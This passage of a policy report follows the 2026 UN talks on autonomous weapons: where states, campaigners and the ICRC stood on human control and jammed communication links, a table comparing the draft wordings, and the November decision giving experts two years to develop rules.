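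Jamming is an obvious reason why intervention might not be feasible, though the American delegation did not mention it in that statement. The delegation also wanted forces to deactivate a weapon, where feasible, once it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which they activated it. That would hardly limit a free-search drone, which arguably serves its purpose as long as it is looking for a target. The United States did regard three measures as always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm.

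Israel argued that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its mission plan and the decision to activate it, without continuous supervision. It opposed wording that might require a human decision about each use, and wanted the measures to apply only "where appropriate". Under this approach, a state would not need to cite jamming as an excuse for leaving a weapon unsupervised, because the rules would not require supervision.

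China told the group that some small autonomous weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. It cited this as a reason to soften the deactivation measure, so that developers would build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed". But the example could equally support a stricter rule, because it suggests that a weapon can stop safely without receiving an order. China called human control a core element but also wanted to keep the statement that control need not be constant.

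At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said human control was important but wanted states to decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. Under that approach, Russia could argue that its operators exercised control over the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July by choosing the petrol station as the target.

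Ukraine did not ask for an exception for jamming, although its forces face jamming every day. It supported the limits on autonomous weapons and noted that similar limits date back to 1907. It also opposed removing the text's explanation of control, because "certain actors" could exploit its absence. This fits Ukraine's own requirement that a human verify targets. But Ukraine wanted the text to mention military necessity, which a future government might cite to argue for an exception.

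### What campaigners and the ICRC wanted

The campaigners' demands were more compatible with a lost communications link than their slogans about human control might suggest. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on September 1, Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the limits on time, space, target types and engagements, to let only humans change a weapon's targets, and to attach the word "human" to both judgment and control. It also called for an ability to deactivate or neutralise weapons. A link would be the easiest way to provide this, but a timer might do so in part.

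The ICRC told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It regarded all the listed measures as compulsory, and its working paper again asked for its two rules on targets, which exclude people and anything that is not military by nature. Jamming would not excuse breaking either rule, since both apply to the weapon's design and targets.

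The final text disappointed many of the states that had sought stronger rules. The UN disarmament office's (UNODA) list of documents shows a revised draft appeared on September 3, the day before adoption. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. The Korean magazine 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) also reported the loss of wording on human control and protection. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless described the text as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

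### Wordings that let jamming excuse a missing human

This table compares the main wordings that negotiators considered, using a free-search drone that someone launched lawfully and that has since lost its link.

| Wording | Origin | What the drone may do |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention "to the extent feasible" | United States, September 2026 | Carry on, because nobody can intervene |
| Deactivation capability "as needed" | China, September 2026 | Carry on, unless its developers saw a need for it to stop |
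| Control "directly or indirectly", "provided they determine" that the attack is lawful | Chair, September 2026 | Carry on, because a commander decided before launch |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and engagements | December 2025 draft | Carry on until it reaches a limit |
| Capacity to act on a judgment when circumstances require a new one | Norway, September 2026 | Stop, if circumstances could change during the search |
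| Capacity to act on a judgment "throughout the operation" | Ireland, September 2026 | Stop, on a literal reading |

The American wording is the clearest example of jamming excusing a failure to intervene, because it requires a force to intervene but lifts that duty when intervention becomes impossible. The negotiators could close much of this loophole by requiring a force to judge, when it chooses a weapon, whether intervention will be feasible under the jamming it expects.

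Jamming makes no difference under the chair's wording because the human's role can end at launch. Fixed limits are better here because they still apply after the communications link fails, but the December draft lets each state decide how strict they are.

Ireland's wording leaves the least room to use lost communications as an excuse, but it may forbid too much. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles could break the rule if its operator had no time to intervene. Norway's version is more practical because it ties the duty to changes that matter. A simpler improvement would be to require a weapon to deactivate itself within a set time of losing its communications link, except when defending against incoming missiles and drones. China's example suggests that at least some small weapons could already comply.

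A drone that can only finish an attack on a marked target falls outside the definition, so these wordings would have little effect on it. Ordinary law on precautions would still apply to its last 20 seconds of flight. A treaty could therefore severely restrict free search and still allow the method that saves many of the attacks jamming would otherwise stop.

### The decision of November 21, 2026

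By the middle of the CCW's review conference in November, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. States disagreed about the timetable and about whether the agreement should be binding. Seven countries wanted a draft protocol in 2027, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

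On November 21, the conference gave experts two years to develop rules but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most states favoured a binding agreement, while countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. The American treasury secretary said that month that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of this in any written statement from their talks.

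The CCW works by consensus, so any major power could block a rule requiring a live link, or weaken the limits that apply without one. In September, China asked the group to remove duration and geographical scope from the list of measures and keep only the types of target.
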